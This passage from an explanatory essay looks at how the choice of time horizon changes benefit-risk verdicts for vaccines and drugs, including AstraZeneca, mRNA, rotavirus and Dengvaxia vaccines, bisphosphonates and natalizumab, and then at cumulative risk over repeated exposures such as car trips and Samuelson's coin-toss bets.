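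The infection columns for the two countries are not directly comparable. The British rates came from a population survey, which also detects undiagnosed infections, while the Australian rates came from confirmed cases. This probably explains part of the much higher ICU rate per infection in the Australian rows.

The verdict also depended on which outcomes were compared. For Australians in their fifties at the low infection level, the vaccine caused 2.7 cases of the clotting syndrome TTS per 100,000 and prevented 4.6 hospital admissions but only 1.4 ICU admissions. Its benefit therefore exceeded its harm when TTS cases were weighed against hospital admissions, but not when they were weighed against ICU admissions. The vaccine also came out ahead when the same outcome was counted on both sides. About a quarter of Australian TTS patients had needed intensive care and 3% had died, which implies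 0.7 ICU admissions caused against 1.4 prevented, and about 0.08 deaths caused against 0.1 prevented. TTS seemed to be more severe in younger people, so these averages somewhat understate the harm to the youngest.

EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* also assumed 80% effectiveness, over four months. Its monthly infection rates of 55, 401 and 886 per 100,000 add up to 220, 1,604 and 3,544 over that period. The last figure matches Australia's high scenario, which used European data from January 2021. The agency found that the benefits grew with age and with the infection rate, and that they outweighed the risks for adults of all ages. It left each country to decide how to use the vaccine. EMA's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) adds that the committee tried several assumptions about the strength and duration of protection, and two about the number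 of clots, one of which allowed for unreported cases.

All three bodies used a window of about four months, so its length cannot explain why their advice differed. They had different reasons for choosing it. The Australian government chose 16 weeks because the country had taken roughly that long to suppress earlier outbreaks. The University of Western Australia's *Benefits of AstraZeneca vaccine outweigh risks* used the same figure as the time people might wait for a different vaccine. The Winton Centre stressed that the benefit would continue after week 16 and the risk would not.

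### How the advice moved with infections

In Britain the advice became more cautious as infections fell. On April 7, 2021, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the government, recommended that healthy adults under 30 have a different vaccine if one was available. The daily infection rate fell from 2 per 10,000 in March to about 0.6 by the end of April, according to the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021). Scaling the earlier figures to that rate gives 0.8 ICU admissions prevented per 100,000 people in their thirties over 16 weeks, almost exactly the number of clots in the April estimate.

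A week later, JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) extended the preference to people in their thirties. The UK government's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40* (2021) gave falling infection rates as one reason, since they lowered a young person's chance of serious illness. The committee also had models that predicted a sharp rise in cases in the second half of the year. A longer time horizon would have included that predicted wave, which would have counted heavily in favor of vaccination.

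Protection through the later wave would not have counted in favor of AstraZeneca's vaccine in particular, because the comparator was the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, and either would also protect people through that wave if it was available within a few weeks. AstraZeneca's only advantage is the protection it gives in the meantime, so the relevant horizon is the length of the wait, however long the protection lasts. On the British figures for March, a person in their thirties would do better to wait if the alternative was less than about five weeks away. At the rate of late April, the limit was about 16 weeks. These estimates count only ICU admissions and ignore the other vaccines' own rare harms, but they fit the conditions set by JCVI, which wanted the alternative only where it caused no substantial delay. If infections rose or supplies failed, any authorized vaccine would be better than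 none for this age group.

Australia first tightened its advice on AstraZeneca's vaccine and then relaxed it. The country's advisory group on immunization, ATAGI, made Pfizer's the preferred vaccine for people under 50 on April 8 and raised that age to 60 on June 17 after new data on the clots, as The Conversation's *Under 40s can ask their GP for an AstraZeneca shot* recounts. Infections were very rare at the time. Within weeks the Delta variant was spreading in Sydney, and Pfizer's vaccine was scarce. In a July statement on outbreaks, ATAGI asked people under 60 who could not get Pfizer's vaccine immediately to reconsider AstraZeneca's.

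That statement compared Sydney's total so far, about 10 infections per 100,000 people, with 29 per 100,000 in the country's first wave, the basis of the low scenario. But the benefit of a vaccine given today depends on future infections. Sydney was recording 2 new infections per 100,000 people a day, and at that rate it would have 224 per 100,000 over the next 16 weeks. That is close to the medium scenario, in which the government judged the benefits greater than the risks for all adults. In Fairfield, a badly affected district, the rate was more than five times as high.

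On July 24, ATAGI (2021) advised every adult in greater Sydney to strongly consider any available vaccine, including AstraZeneca's, instead of waiting. It cited the growing outbreak, the shortage of Pfizer doses and signs that Delta might cause more severe illness. It also noted that protection takes two or three weeks to develop after a first dose. The simple break-even formula leaves out this delay, which matters most when the break-even time is short.

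Neither country restricted second doses for people who had tolerated the first. British data showed only 1.5 TTS cases per million second doses, compared with about 20 per million first doses in Australia. K is therefore far smaller for the second dose in people who tolerated the first.

Four years later, Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, estimated the vaccine's benefits and harms in Europe from December 2020 to the end of 2021. For people in their twenties, they reported 39 TTS cases against about 98 ICU admissions and 12 deaths prevented. (Their table labels the benefits as rates per 100,000, but they must be totals, since the entry for hospital admissions among people in their sixties is 57,016.) That is 2.5 ICU admissions prevented per TTS case, compared with 0.7 in Britain's low-infection analysis.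 The vaccine prevented more deaths in this age group than TTS caused if fewer than 31% of the TTS cases were fatal.

This is decent evidence that a longer window favored vaccinating young adults at the infection rates Europe actually had, but it is weaker than it looks. The clot reports end in July 2021 while the benefits run to December, although the researchers themselves recommend counting both over the same period. Doctors and companies do not report every case, so the true number of clots was probably higher. The study also compared using the AstraZeneca vaccine with not using it while the use of other vaccines stayed the same, so the result is little help in judging whether young people should have had a different one.

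### Heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines

The Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines, which use messenger RNA (mRNA), can in rare cases cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, soon after vaccination. Most cases occur in teenage boys and young men. In 2021 the FDA had to decide whether to license Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over. Yang and colleagues explain that FDA analysts compared vaccination with no vaccination in males aged 16 to 29, the group at greatest risk of myocarditis. They weighed the COVID-19 cases, hospital stays, ICU admissions and deaths that vaccination would prevent against the myocarditis cases it would cause and the resulting hospital stays and deaths.

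The FDA limited the analysis to six months after vaccination because it expected protection to last about that long. This is a better reason than the duration of past outbreaks, since it ties the window to what the vaccine does. However, the analysis excludes the benefit of any protection that remains after six months.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a spreadsheet in which analysts could change the time horizon. It calculated the vaccine's benefit from four inputs: the rate of hospital admission for COVID-19, including the share of patients who needed intensive care or died; the proportion of the population already vaccinated; the time horizon; and the vaccine's expected effectiveness over that horizon. The agency could reuse the spreadsheet for later safety questions.

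Science News' *The benefits of COVID-19 mRNA vaccines outweigh the risk of rare heart inflammation* reported the CDC's estimates from June 2021. For every million second doses in men aged 24 to 29, the agency expected 15 to 18 cases of myocarditis and expected the vaccines to prevent 936 hospital admissions, 215 ICU admissions and 13 deaths. In women of the same age, it expected 2 cases of myocarditis and expected the vaccines to prevent 1,459 hospital admissions.

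The margin is so large that the exact horizon hardly matters. If a shorter window or a lower infection rate cut the men's benefit to a tenth, vaccination would still prevent about 94 hospital admissions, compared with 18 cases of myocarditis. The number of ICU admissions prevented would be about 21, close to the number of myocarditis cases.

The harm estimate was at least as uncertain as the window. Citeline's *CDC Data More Positive on Myocarditis Benefit-Risk Than FDA’s Assessment of Pfizer’s Vaccine* traced much of the gap between the two agencies' assessments to their myocarditis data. The CDC relied on VAERS, a national system for reporting suspected side effects, while the FDA's worst case used insurance claims, which gave much higher rates. As with stenting, doubling the estimated harm doubles the break-even time.

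US agencies later used the same kind of comparison for a shingles vaccine, after monitoring suggested a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. According to Yang and colleagues, the analysis compared shingles cases prevented with possible extra cases of the syndrome in adults aged 50 and over, and helped the CDC decide to keep recommending the vaccine.

### Rotavirus vaccines and bowel obstruction

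Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children. The vaccines now in use slightly raise the risk of intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction that is fatal if treated too late. An earlier vaccine, RotaShield, left the market because of the same problem. Most of the extra cases occur in the week after the first dose, while the protection lasts for several years.

A baby's age at the first dose affects the size of the early harm. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012) gives a pooled risk of intussusception 5.5 times the normal level in the week after that dose. The normal level rises tenfold between three and six months of age, so the same multiple produces many more cases in older babies. For this reason, the World Health Organization recommended in 2009 that babies start the course before 15 weeks of age and finish it by 32 weeks.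 These limits reduced the harm, but they also left many babies unprotected in poorer countries, where late vaccination is common.

Patel and colleagues modeled both policies in 158 low- and middle-income countries, counting deaths before the age of five.

| Policy | Rotavirus deaths prevented | Intussusception deaths caused |
|---|---|---|
| With age limit | 155,800 | 253 |
| Without age limit | 203,000 | 547 |
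| Difference | 47,200 | 294 |

Removing the limit would prevent roughly 150 deaths for each death it caused. To justify keeping the limit, an analyst would have to give a death caused by the vaccine about 150 times the weight of a death it prevents. The result holds even though the researchers assumed that protection would wane: for Africa and Asia, where most of the deaths occur, they set effectiveness after a full course at 67% in the first year of life and 34% after it. They also assumed that a quarter of intussusception cases in those regions would be fatal, about twice the rate in a large African study.

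A French analysis varied the assumed duration of protection. Escolano, Mueller and Tubert-Bitter (2020), in *Accounting for indirect protection in the benefit–risk ratio estimation of rotavirus vaccination*, compared hospital admissions for rotavirus prevented in children under five with admissions for vaccine-induced intussusception in babies under one. With about 10% of babies vaccinated, as in France at the time, they estimated 277 admissions prevented for each one caused, assuming that protection faded to nothing over the fourth and fifth years of life. The ratio was 255 if protection ended after the third year and 295 if it did not fade after the age of two.

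The assumption about duration changed the benefit-risk ratio by at most 8%. Leaving out indirect protection, which unvaccinated children get when the virus spreads less, lowered the ratio by about 40%, to 164. Even then, if the benefit were spread evenly over five years, it would offset the vaccine's harm in less than two weeks.

The estimate for deaths is more doubtful. The model predicted that the vaccines would prevent 2.3 deaths a year and cause 0.006, or about 0.05 over the nine years they had been on sale by 2015. Yet that year French authorities withdrew their recommendation of the vaccines after two children died of intussusception following delays in their care. If the vaccines caused both deaths, the ratio would be closer to 10 to 1 than to the model's 370 to 1. That would still favor vaccination, but the margin depends much more on how quickly sick babies reach a hospital than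 on how long protection lasts.

### Whether a longer window simply assumes lasting protection

A skeptic might say that these longer windows prove little, because an analyst can make almost any vaccine look good by assuming that it keeps working. The way to test this is to include the loss of protection in the calculation. Abrams and colleagues used a curve in which protection builds up after the dose and later decays exponentially. If we ignore the build-up and let protection decay at a rate ω per month from the start, the benefit up to a horizon of T months is

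(g/ω) × (1 − e^(−ωT)).

This never exceeds g/ω, however long the horizon. The average duration of protection is 1/ω, so the vaccine can break even only if protection lasts longer on average than K/g, the break-even time with constant protection.

In the quiet period of the opening example, K/g was 10 months. If protection lasts 12 months on average, the break-even time more than doubles, to about 21 months. If it lasts 9 months on average, the vaccine never breaks even. In the epidemic, K/g was one month, and protection that lasts 12 months on average delays break-even by only about a day. The skeptic is therefore right about vaccines that need many months to offset their harm, but not about those that need only weeks. For Britons in their twenties at the low infection level, the break-even time would rise from 22 weeks to about 29 if protection lasted a year on average, and the vaccine would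 never break even if protection lasted less than 22 weeks on average.

A longer window also relies on a forecast of infections, which in 2021 was probably the weaker assumption. But a 16-week window isn't neutral either, because it treats all later protection as worthless, which nobody believed about these vaccines. It is better to set a longer window and let protection fade within it. The CDC did this in a 2023 assessment, which Wallace presented in *Benefit and risk assessment for COVID-19 vaccines*. It covered six months, assumed effectiveness fell by 10% a month after the second month, and tested high and low infection levels. This fading removes only about a sixth of the benefit that constant protection would give over the same period.

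Fading protection can strengthen the case for a vaccine, because immunity from past infection fades too. Pagel, Wilde and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodological Framework for Assessing the Benefit of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination following Previous Infection*, studied children aged 5 to 11 who had already had COVID-19. They point out that one model used by the JCVI assumed that immunity from vaccination and infection never fades, so vaccinating after a large wave could show almost no benefit.

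Their own analysis covered six months and assumed that both kinds of immunity fade. In their middle estimate, protection against hospital admission started at 99.5% after an infection and 100% after vaccination of a previously infected child, and each then fell by 1.3 percentage points a month. Because both fall at the same rate, the vaccine's added protection stays constant over the six months, and its size depends on how long ago the child was infected. The vaccine adds about 6 points if the infection came four months before the dose took full effect, and 20 points if it came fifteen months before. The benefit also depends on how many children catch the virus in those six months, so the researchers ran the calculation for every infection rate from 0% to 100%.

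## Early benefit and delayed harm: drugs and a dengue vaccine

The COVID-19 and rotavirus vaccines caused nearly all their known harm within weeks, so a longer horizon mostly added benefit. Some other interventions help from the start but cause their worst harm years later, so a short horizon makes them look better than they are. Even a longer horizon can mislead if the analyst reports a single average rate, because including the early years of benefit makes the later harm look smaller.

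Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue, had both problems. Dengue is a mosquito-borne viral infection. Most infections are mild or cause no symptoms, but WHO's *Dengue vaccine* (2018) estimates that dengue hospitalizes about 500,000 people and kills about 20,000 each year.

### Dengvaxia's first three years

The manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, funded two large trials. Capeding and colleagues reported the Asian trial, which enrolled 10,275 children aged 2 to 14, in *Clinical efficacy and safety of a novel tetravalent dengue vaccine* (2014). Villar and colleagues reported the Latin American trial, which enrolled 20,869 children aged 9 to 16, in *Efficacy of a tetravalent dengue vaccine in children in Latin America* (2014). In both trials, two-thirds of the children received the vaccine and one-third received a placebo, in three doses over a year. Researchers then kept in regular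 contact with the families until month 25.

The vaccine cut dengue illness by 56.5% in Asia and 60.8% in Latin America, where it also cut hospital admissions for dengue by 80.3%. Capeding and colleagues concluded that the vaccine had a good safety profile. The illness figures cover only about one year, because the researchers started counting cases four weeks after the third dose.

After month 25 the researchers mainly monitored hospital admissions. In *Efficacy and long-term safety of a dengue vaccine in regions of endemic disease*, Hadinegoro, Arredondo-García and colleagues (2015) combined the third-year results of these trials and a smaller one. Dengue put 65 of 22,177 vaccinated children in hospital, compared with 39 of 11,089 in the control group, a relative risk of 0.84. But the relative risk was 0.50 for children aged nine and over and 1.58 for younger ones. *Dengue vaccine: local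 decisions, global consequences* reports a relative risk of 7.45 for Asian children who had their first dose between the ages of two and five. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 314, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

Averaging over a longer period almost hides this increase. WHO's *Background Paper on Dengue Vaccines* (2018) gives the same age group a relative risk of 1.26 (interval 0.76 to 2.13) over more than four years of follow-up. From that figure alone, an analyst would see a small, statistically doubtful excess, but not that it was concentrated in the third year.

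Nobody knew in 2015 how long the extra risk would last. Simmons called this "a critical question" in an editorial quoted in CIDRAP's *Dengue vaccine may drop hospital risk in older kids but not younger*. Regulators began to license the vaccine that December, generally for people aged nine and over, in whom the trials had found no extra risk. In 2016 WHO advised countries to consider the vaccine only where at least 70% of the target age group had already had dengue, and not to use it where fewer than 50% had.

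### Why an earlier infection matters

Dengue has four types. Infection with one gives lasting immunity to that type but only three months to two years of protection against the others. A second infection, with a different type, is the most likely to be severe. One reason is that antibodies left over from the first infection can attach to the new type without disabling it, which helps it enter immune cells (Paz-Bailey, Adams and colleagues, *Dengue Vaccine*, 2021). Third and fourth infections are usually mild.

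The leading explanation of the delayed harm is that the vaccine acts like a silent infection. It takes the place of the dangerous second infection in a child who has had dengue once, but in a child who has never had dengue it takes the place of the first, so that child's first real infection is more likely to be severe. The harm comes late because the vaccine also gives these children some temporary protection, and because it appears only once they catch dengue. Age was partly a stand-in for past infection. Sanofi's *CYD14 results summary* reports that 51% of the Asian children aged two to five had antibodies to dengue at the start, compared with 81% of those aged 12 to 14.

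The researchers could not test this explanation directly at first, because they had taken blood before vaccination from only about a fifth of the children in Asia and a tenth of those in Latin America. But they had stored blood from everyone at month 13. The company developed a test for antibodies to a protein that the dengue virus makes and the vaccine does not, and used it on those samples to infer who had had dengue before the first dose. *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (Sridhar et al., 2018) reported the five-year results.

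| Share in hospital with dengue within five years | Vaccine | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier dengue, aged 2–16 | 3.06% | 1.87% |
| No earlier dengue, aged 9–16 | 1.57% | 1.09% |
| Earlier dengue, aged 2–16 | 0.75% | 2.47% |
| Earlier dengue, aged 9–16 | 0.38% | 1.88% |

The harm to children without earlier dengue is clear for the whole age range, with a hazard ratio of 1.75 (interval 1.14 to 2.70). In the licensed age group, nine and over, the ratio was 1.41 and the data are also compatible with no harm. Still, the rates of severe dengue in that age group fit the explanation well. Over five years, WHO gives 4.0 severe cases per 1,000 vaccinated children without earlier dengue, which is close to the 4.8 for unvaccinated children who had already had dengue and well above the 1.7 for unvaccinated children who had not.

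Laydon, Dorigatti and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy profile of the CYD-TDV dengue vaccine revealed by Bayesian survival analysis*, estimated a much larger long-term increase in hospitalization, about sixfold for people without earlier dengue, before allowing for temporary protection. Much of that figure comes from an assumption, based on earlier work, that a symptomatic second infection is four times as likely as a first to need hospital care. Only the remaining factor of 1.5 came from the trial data, which covered about three years.

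### What the five-year average hides

Paz-Bailey and colleagues report the hazard ratio by period for children aged 9 to 16 without earlier dengue. They describe the comparison group as children with earlier dengue, but this seems to be a slip, since the ratios fit the overall figure of 1.41 for vaccine against control. If the unvaccinated children's risk was the same every year, the ratios can be used to roughly compare cumulative risk.

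| Period after first dose | Hazard ratio in that period | Cumulative risk relative to control, by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Year 3 | 2.64 | 1.39 |
| Year 4 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Years 5–6 | 0.80 | 1.24 |

On these figures, the vaccine reduced hospital admissions among such children for two years, but by about month 27, two months after the trials' active follow-up ended, later excess admissions had cancelled out that reduction. The confidence interval for every period includes 1, so the exact course is uncertain, but early benefit followed by harm is the pattern the silent-infection explanation predicts.

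In the last row, the verdict may be changing again. By year five, some vaccinated children have already had their dangerous infection, while some unvaccinated children are only now having theirs. WHO's modelers predicted that where nearly everyone eventually catches dengue at least twice, vaccination would in time prevent as many cases among these children as it had caused. For nine-year-olds, they expected this within ten years only where at least 80% of that age group had already had dengue. With a shorter horizon, the required percentage is higher. *The Long-Term Safety, Public Health Impact, and Cost-Effectiveness of Routine Vaccination*, a 2016 comparison of several models, followed simulated children for 30 years. Where 30% or fewer of nine-year-olds had had dengue, it still found extra hospital admissions among children without an earlier infection.

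No trial data can confirm the second reversal, because follow-up ended after about six years. The reversal would also be a weak reason to vaccinate a child known never to have had dengue. Fairly good evidence supports the harm in years three and four, but only models predict the later gain, and a better vaccine might arrive in the meantime.

### Testing before vaccinating

For the population as a whole, Dengvaxia still looked beneficial over five years. In the licensed age group, it prevented 3.8 severe cases per 1,000 children who had already had dengue and caused 2.3 per 1,000 children who had not. At those rates, vaccinating everyone reduces severe dengue if more than about 38% have had the disease before. If 70% have had it, the vaccine prevents about four severe cases for each one it causes. But it helps and harms different groups of children, and a blood test can tell which group most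 children belong to.

Paz-Bailey and colleagues recommend a test that detects at least 75% of people with earlier dengue and wrongly flags at most 2% of those without it. If half of 10,000 children have had dengue, then at the trial rates, vaccinating all 10,000 prevents 19 severe cases and causes about 12. Vaccinating only those who test positive prevents about 14 and causes 0.2. Testing nearly doubles the net benefit, from about 7 cases to 14, even though it leaves out a quarter of the children who would benefit.

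WHO therefore changed its advice in December 2017, recommending the vaccine only for people who had already had dengue. In April 2018 its expert group made testing before vaccination the preferred strategy. Countries could consider vaccinating without a test in areas where at least 80% of nine-year-olds had had dengue, though the group expected very few areas to qualify. In 2021 the US advisory committee on immunization recommended the vaccine only for children aged 9 to 16 who lived where dengue is endemic and had laboratory evidence of earlier infection.

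The new advice came too late for more than 1.1 million people who had received at least one dose before 2018 without a test for earlier infection, according to *Identification of prior dengue-naïve Dengvaxia recipients with an increased risk*. The same paper cites an estimate of 1,077 severe dengue cases over four years among recipients in the Philippines, which had a public vaccination program. This estimate alone doesn't show whether the program did net harm, because some of these people would have had severe dengue anyway and the vaccine protected others.

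The Philippines stopped the program and suspended sales within days of Sanofi's announcement in November 2017 (Daily Tribune, 2025). In February 2019, the country's drug regulator revoked the vaccine's registration, citing the company's disregard for the regulator's rules (Taylor, 2019, in *Asia Regulatory Roundup*), so the decision was not simply a new judgment of benefit and risk. Court cases continue, and in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss charges against a former health secretary and others (*Dengvaxia trial looms after judge junks motions to dismiss case*, The Manila Times, 2026).

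For children who had received one or two of the three doses, stopping the course could not undo the effects of those doses on their immune systems, and nobody knew whether another dose would raise the risk further. WHO's *Safety of dengue vaccine in the Philippines* notes that no data existed on how the risk to people without earlier dengue varied with the number of doses.

### Bisphosphonates and pauses in treatment

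A patient taking a drug for years can reconsider more easily. Bisphosphonates treat osteoporosis by slowing the breakdown of bone, and they prevent many hip fractures. In rare cases, long use leads to an atypical femoral fracture, a break in the shaft of the thighbone after little or no injury. The licensing trials lasted only three or four years, and *Controversies in the treatment of postmenopausal osteoporosis* explains that reports of these fractures appeared only after patients had used the drugs for longer. Surgeons in Singapore described 17 cases in 2007 and 2008, all in women taking the bisphosphonate alendronate. The cause is uncertain, but one hypothesis in *Management of postmenopausal osteoporosis* is that the drug collects in small stress fractures and keeps them from healing.

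The best comparison of benefit and harm comes from a ten-year study of nearly 200,000 women in Southern California. *Current Status of the Diagnosis and Management of Osteoporosis* summarizes its estimates.

| Duration of treatment | White women | Asian women |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 149 hip fractures prevented, 2 atypical fractures caused | 91 hip fractures prevented, 8 atypical fractures caused |
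| 10 years | Benefit still outweighs harm | Benefit outweighs harm by less |

Over three years, for each atypical fracture they caused, the drugs prevented about 75 hip fractures in White women but only 11 in Asian women. Gani, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence of Atypical Femoral Fracture and Its Mortality in a Single Center*, put the risk of atypical fracture for Asian patients at five to six times that of White and Hispanic patients. A single ratio for all women would overstate the benefit relative to the harm for Asian women, just as combining the Dengvaxia figures obscured the harm to children with no earlier dengue infection.

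Atypical fractures may become more common between three and five years of treatment. Nakafero, McKeever and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility fracture, atypical femoral fracture, and osteonecrosis of jaw after bisphosphonate prescription*, used English records and found 1.93 atypical fractures per 1,000 person-years among patients who kept taking the drugs after three years, and 2.50 after five. The confidence intervals overlap, and the diagnostic codes used to identify these fractures may include some ordinary thighbone fractures.

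Even if the balance is favorable over ten years, a patient may do better with a break in treatment than without one. Someone who has taken the drug for five years has to compare a sixth year with stopping now. Stopping now differs from never having started because bisphosphonates keep protecting bone for some time after the last dose, while the risk of atypical fracture falls quickly. Another year of treatment may therefore add little benefit, even though the benefits of the first five years clearly outweighed the harms. For patients at low risk of ordinary fractures, guidelines recommend three to five years of treatment and then allow a pause of one to three years. For those at high risk, they recommend up to ten years.

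Nakafero and colleagues studied pauses of up to two years and found no increase in ordinary fractures. Compared with continued treatment, the odds ratio was 1.02 for pauses after three years of treatment (interval 0.85 to 1.24) and 0.92 for pauses after five (0.75 to 1.13). These intervals are too wide to rule out a small increase that would matter. In the three-year group, 1,778 of 26,809 patients had an ordinary fracture within two years, or roughly 33 per 1,000 a year. An increase of only 6% would add about 2 fractures per 1,000 a year, which is as many as a pause could prevent by eliminating atypical fractures. Doctors may also have been more willing to pause treatment for patients with stronger bones. An earlier systematic review cited in the study found 20–40% more clinical fractures after interruption, which would make pausing a bad choice for many patients.

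### Natalizumab: whether to start and when to stop

Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, keeps immune cells from entering the brain, where they would damage nerves. It can also allow the JC virus, which is common and normally harmless, to cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that can be fatal. The drug went on sale in the US in 2004. Its manufacturer suspended it in February 2005 after three cases of PML and brought it back with restrictions in July 2006, as *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* recounts. By June 2015 there were 566 confirmed cases of PML.

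The risk rises steeply with the length of treatment. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* gives the incidence for each of the first five years, shown here per 1,000 patients. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient would accept a PML risk of up to 1 in 1,000 for the benefit of each year of treatment. The net benefit of a year, in units of 1 in 1,000, is then 1 minus that year's incidence per 1,000 patients.

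| Year of treatment | PML cases per 1,000 | Net benefit of that year | Net benefit since starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +1.27 |
| 3 | 1.84 | −0.84 | +0.43 |
| 4 | 2.36 | −1.36 | −0.93 |
| 5 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −2.26 |

The drug is a good choice for this patient if treatment stops after two years, but a bad one if it must continue for five. Being able to stop can therefore justify starting a drug that would otherwise be rejected. At the end of year three, the total benefit still exceeds the total harm, so a doctor who looked only at the results since the start would see no reason to stop, even though the third year did more harm than good. In practice, stopping may also cause harm because the disease can become active again, which would be a reason to continue.

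The risk of PML depends heavily on whether a blood test finds antibodies to the JC virus. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* puts the risk at 0.07 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies. For patients who have them, it estimates a six-year risk of 17 per 1,000, or 27 per 1,000 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. The overall rate in 2015, about 4 per 1,000, is more than 50 times the risk for patients without antibodies and less than a quarter of the six-year risk for patients with them. With a risk of 0.07 per 1,000, the patient in the example would have no reason to stop treatment in year three.

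Antibody levels refine the estimate further. Over six years, the risk is about 0.2% for patients with an antibody index of 0.9 or less and 0.9% for those with an index between 0.9 and 1.5, according to *Long-term effects of natalizumab on MRI activity and clinical outcomes*, a study of Japanese patients. In that study, 40 of the 45 patients who stopped treatment because of concern about PML had recorded an index above 0.9 at least once. *Molecular biomarkers in multiple sclerosis* describes individual risk estimates for each year of treatment, which let doctors repeat the benefit-risk assessment annually. Longer intervals between doses are an alternative to stopping, and a 2019 analysis of a patient registry found that they were associated with a lower risk of PML.

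## Repeated exposure and harms that cannot be recovered from

A patient on natalizumab decides about once a year whether to accept another year's risk. Other exposures come in much smaller units, such as car trips, and the risk of each one can be too small to notice. If each use carries a chance p of harm, the chance of escaping harm in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

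As with risk over time, the product np approximates the cumulative risk well when np is small. After 1/p uses, np gives 100%, but the cumulative risk is about 63%. The formula also applies when many people each use something once, so a very rare chatbot failure is almost certain to happen to somebody if enough people use the chatbot.

The formula assumes that every use carries the same risk. If some people are more vulnerable than others, applying the formula to the average risk overstates the share of people who eventually come to harm. With an average risk of 1 in 1,000 per use, the formula gives 63% after 1,000 uses. But if half the users have a risk of 2 in 1,000 and the other half have none, only 43% of all users come to harm, because some of the later uses are by people who have already been harmed or were never at risk.

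### Seat belts, per trip and per lifetime

In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. The psychologists estimated that about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. Over that many trips, those odds give a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

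A study of 79 people, mostly students, compared two descriptions of the same risks. One group saw the risks for a single trip and the other saw them for 40,000 trips.

| Response | Single-trip figures | Lifetime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their use of seat belts | 10% | 39% |
| Favored a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

When both groups later saw both descriptions, 80% found the lifetime version more convincing.

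Some of the difference between the groups may be due to the arguments that came with each description, rather than to the time horizon. The single-trip group read that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". The study also measured intentions rather than belt use, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that the new attitudes would last, since every safe trip without a belt rewards the driver for not wearing one.

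An earlier experiment in the same paper supports their explanation and doesn't have this problem. Players managing an imaginary farm could insure it against five hazards. The premium was always $500 and the expected loss always $495, but only 33% of players insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, compared with 73% for a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980. An uninsured player who suffered the larger loss would have lost the farm. People seem to ignore a hazard when its probability is below some level, however bad the outcome, and a longer horizon can raise the probability above that level.

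A longer horizon shouldn't change the verdict on seat belts, though, because the effort of wearing one also recurs on every trip. Suppose a belt halves the risk of death and takes five seconds to fasten, and a fatal accident shortens life by 40 years. On one trip, the belt saves an average of 180 seconds of life for five seconds of effort. Over 40,000 trips, it saves about 83 days for a little over two days of effort. The ratio is 36 to 1 in both cases. A driver who would refuse the belt for a single trip but wear it for a lifetime of trips is misjudging one of those choices, most likely the single trip.

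### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes a similar pair of answers, which he thought inconsistent. He offered a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take a hundred such bets. A hundred tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing money overall.

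Samuelson proved that this combination can violate expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a value (utility) to each level of wealth and chooses the option with the highest average utility. His proof assumes that the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, the colleague would therefore want to refuse the last one, whatever the results so far. That would make the 99th toss the last, so the colleague would want to refuse it too, and so on back to the first toss.

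Repetition reduces the chance of a loss, but it also raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson's remedy was to divide the risk. A hundred tosses that each win $2 or lose $1 have nearly the same small chance of an overall loss, but can lose at most $100, the same as the original single bet. Likewise, an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles its largest possible loss, and becomes safer for each of its owners only if more owners share that loss.

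A health service spreads the risk of a treatment over many patients, but one person who has the treatment a hundred times accumulates all of the risk.

Several economists have questioned how widely the theorem applies. Samuelson himself warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth accepting if single bets became acceptable at higher incomes. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". But Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found the reverse for people who become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer, a standard assumption in economics. In one of Whelan's examples, a person must have $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept it eleven times. Eleven losses would leave that person with $3, and in Whelan's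 model being almost penniless is so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs a large expected gain.

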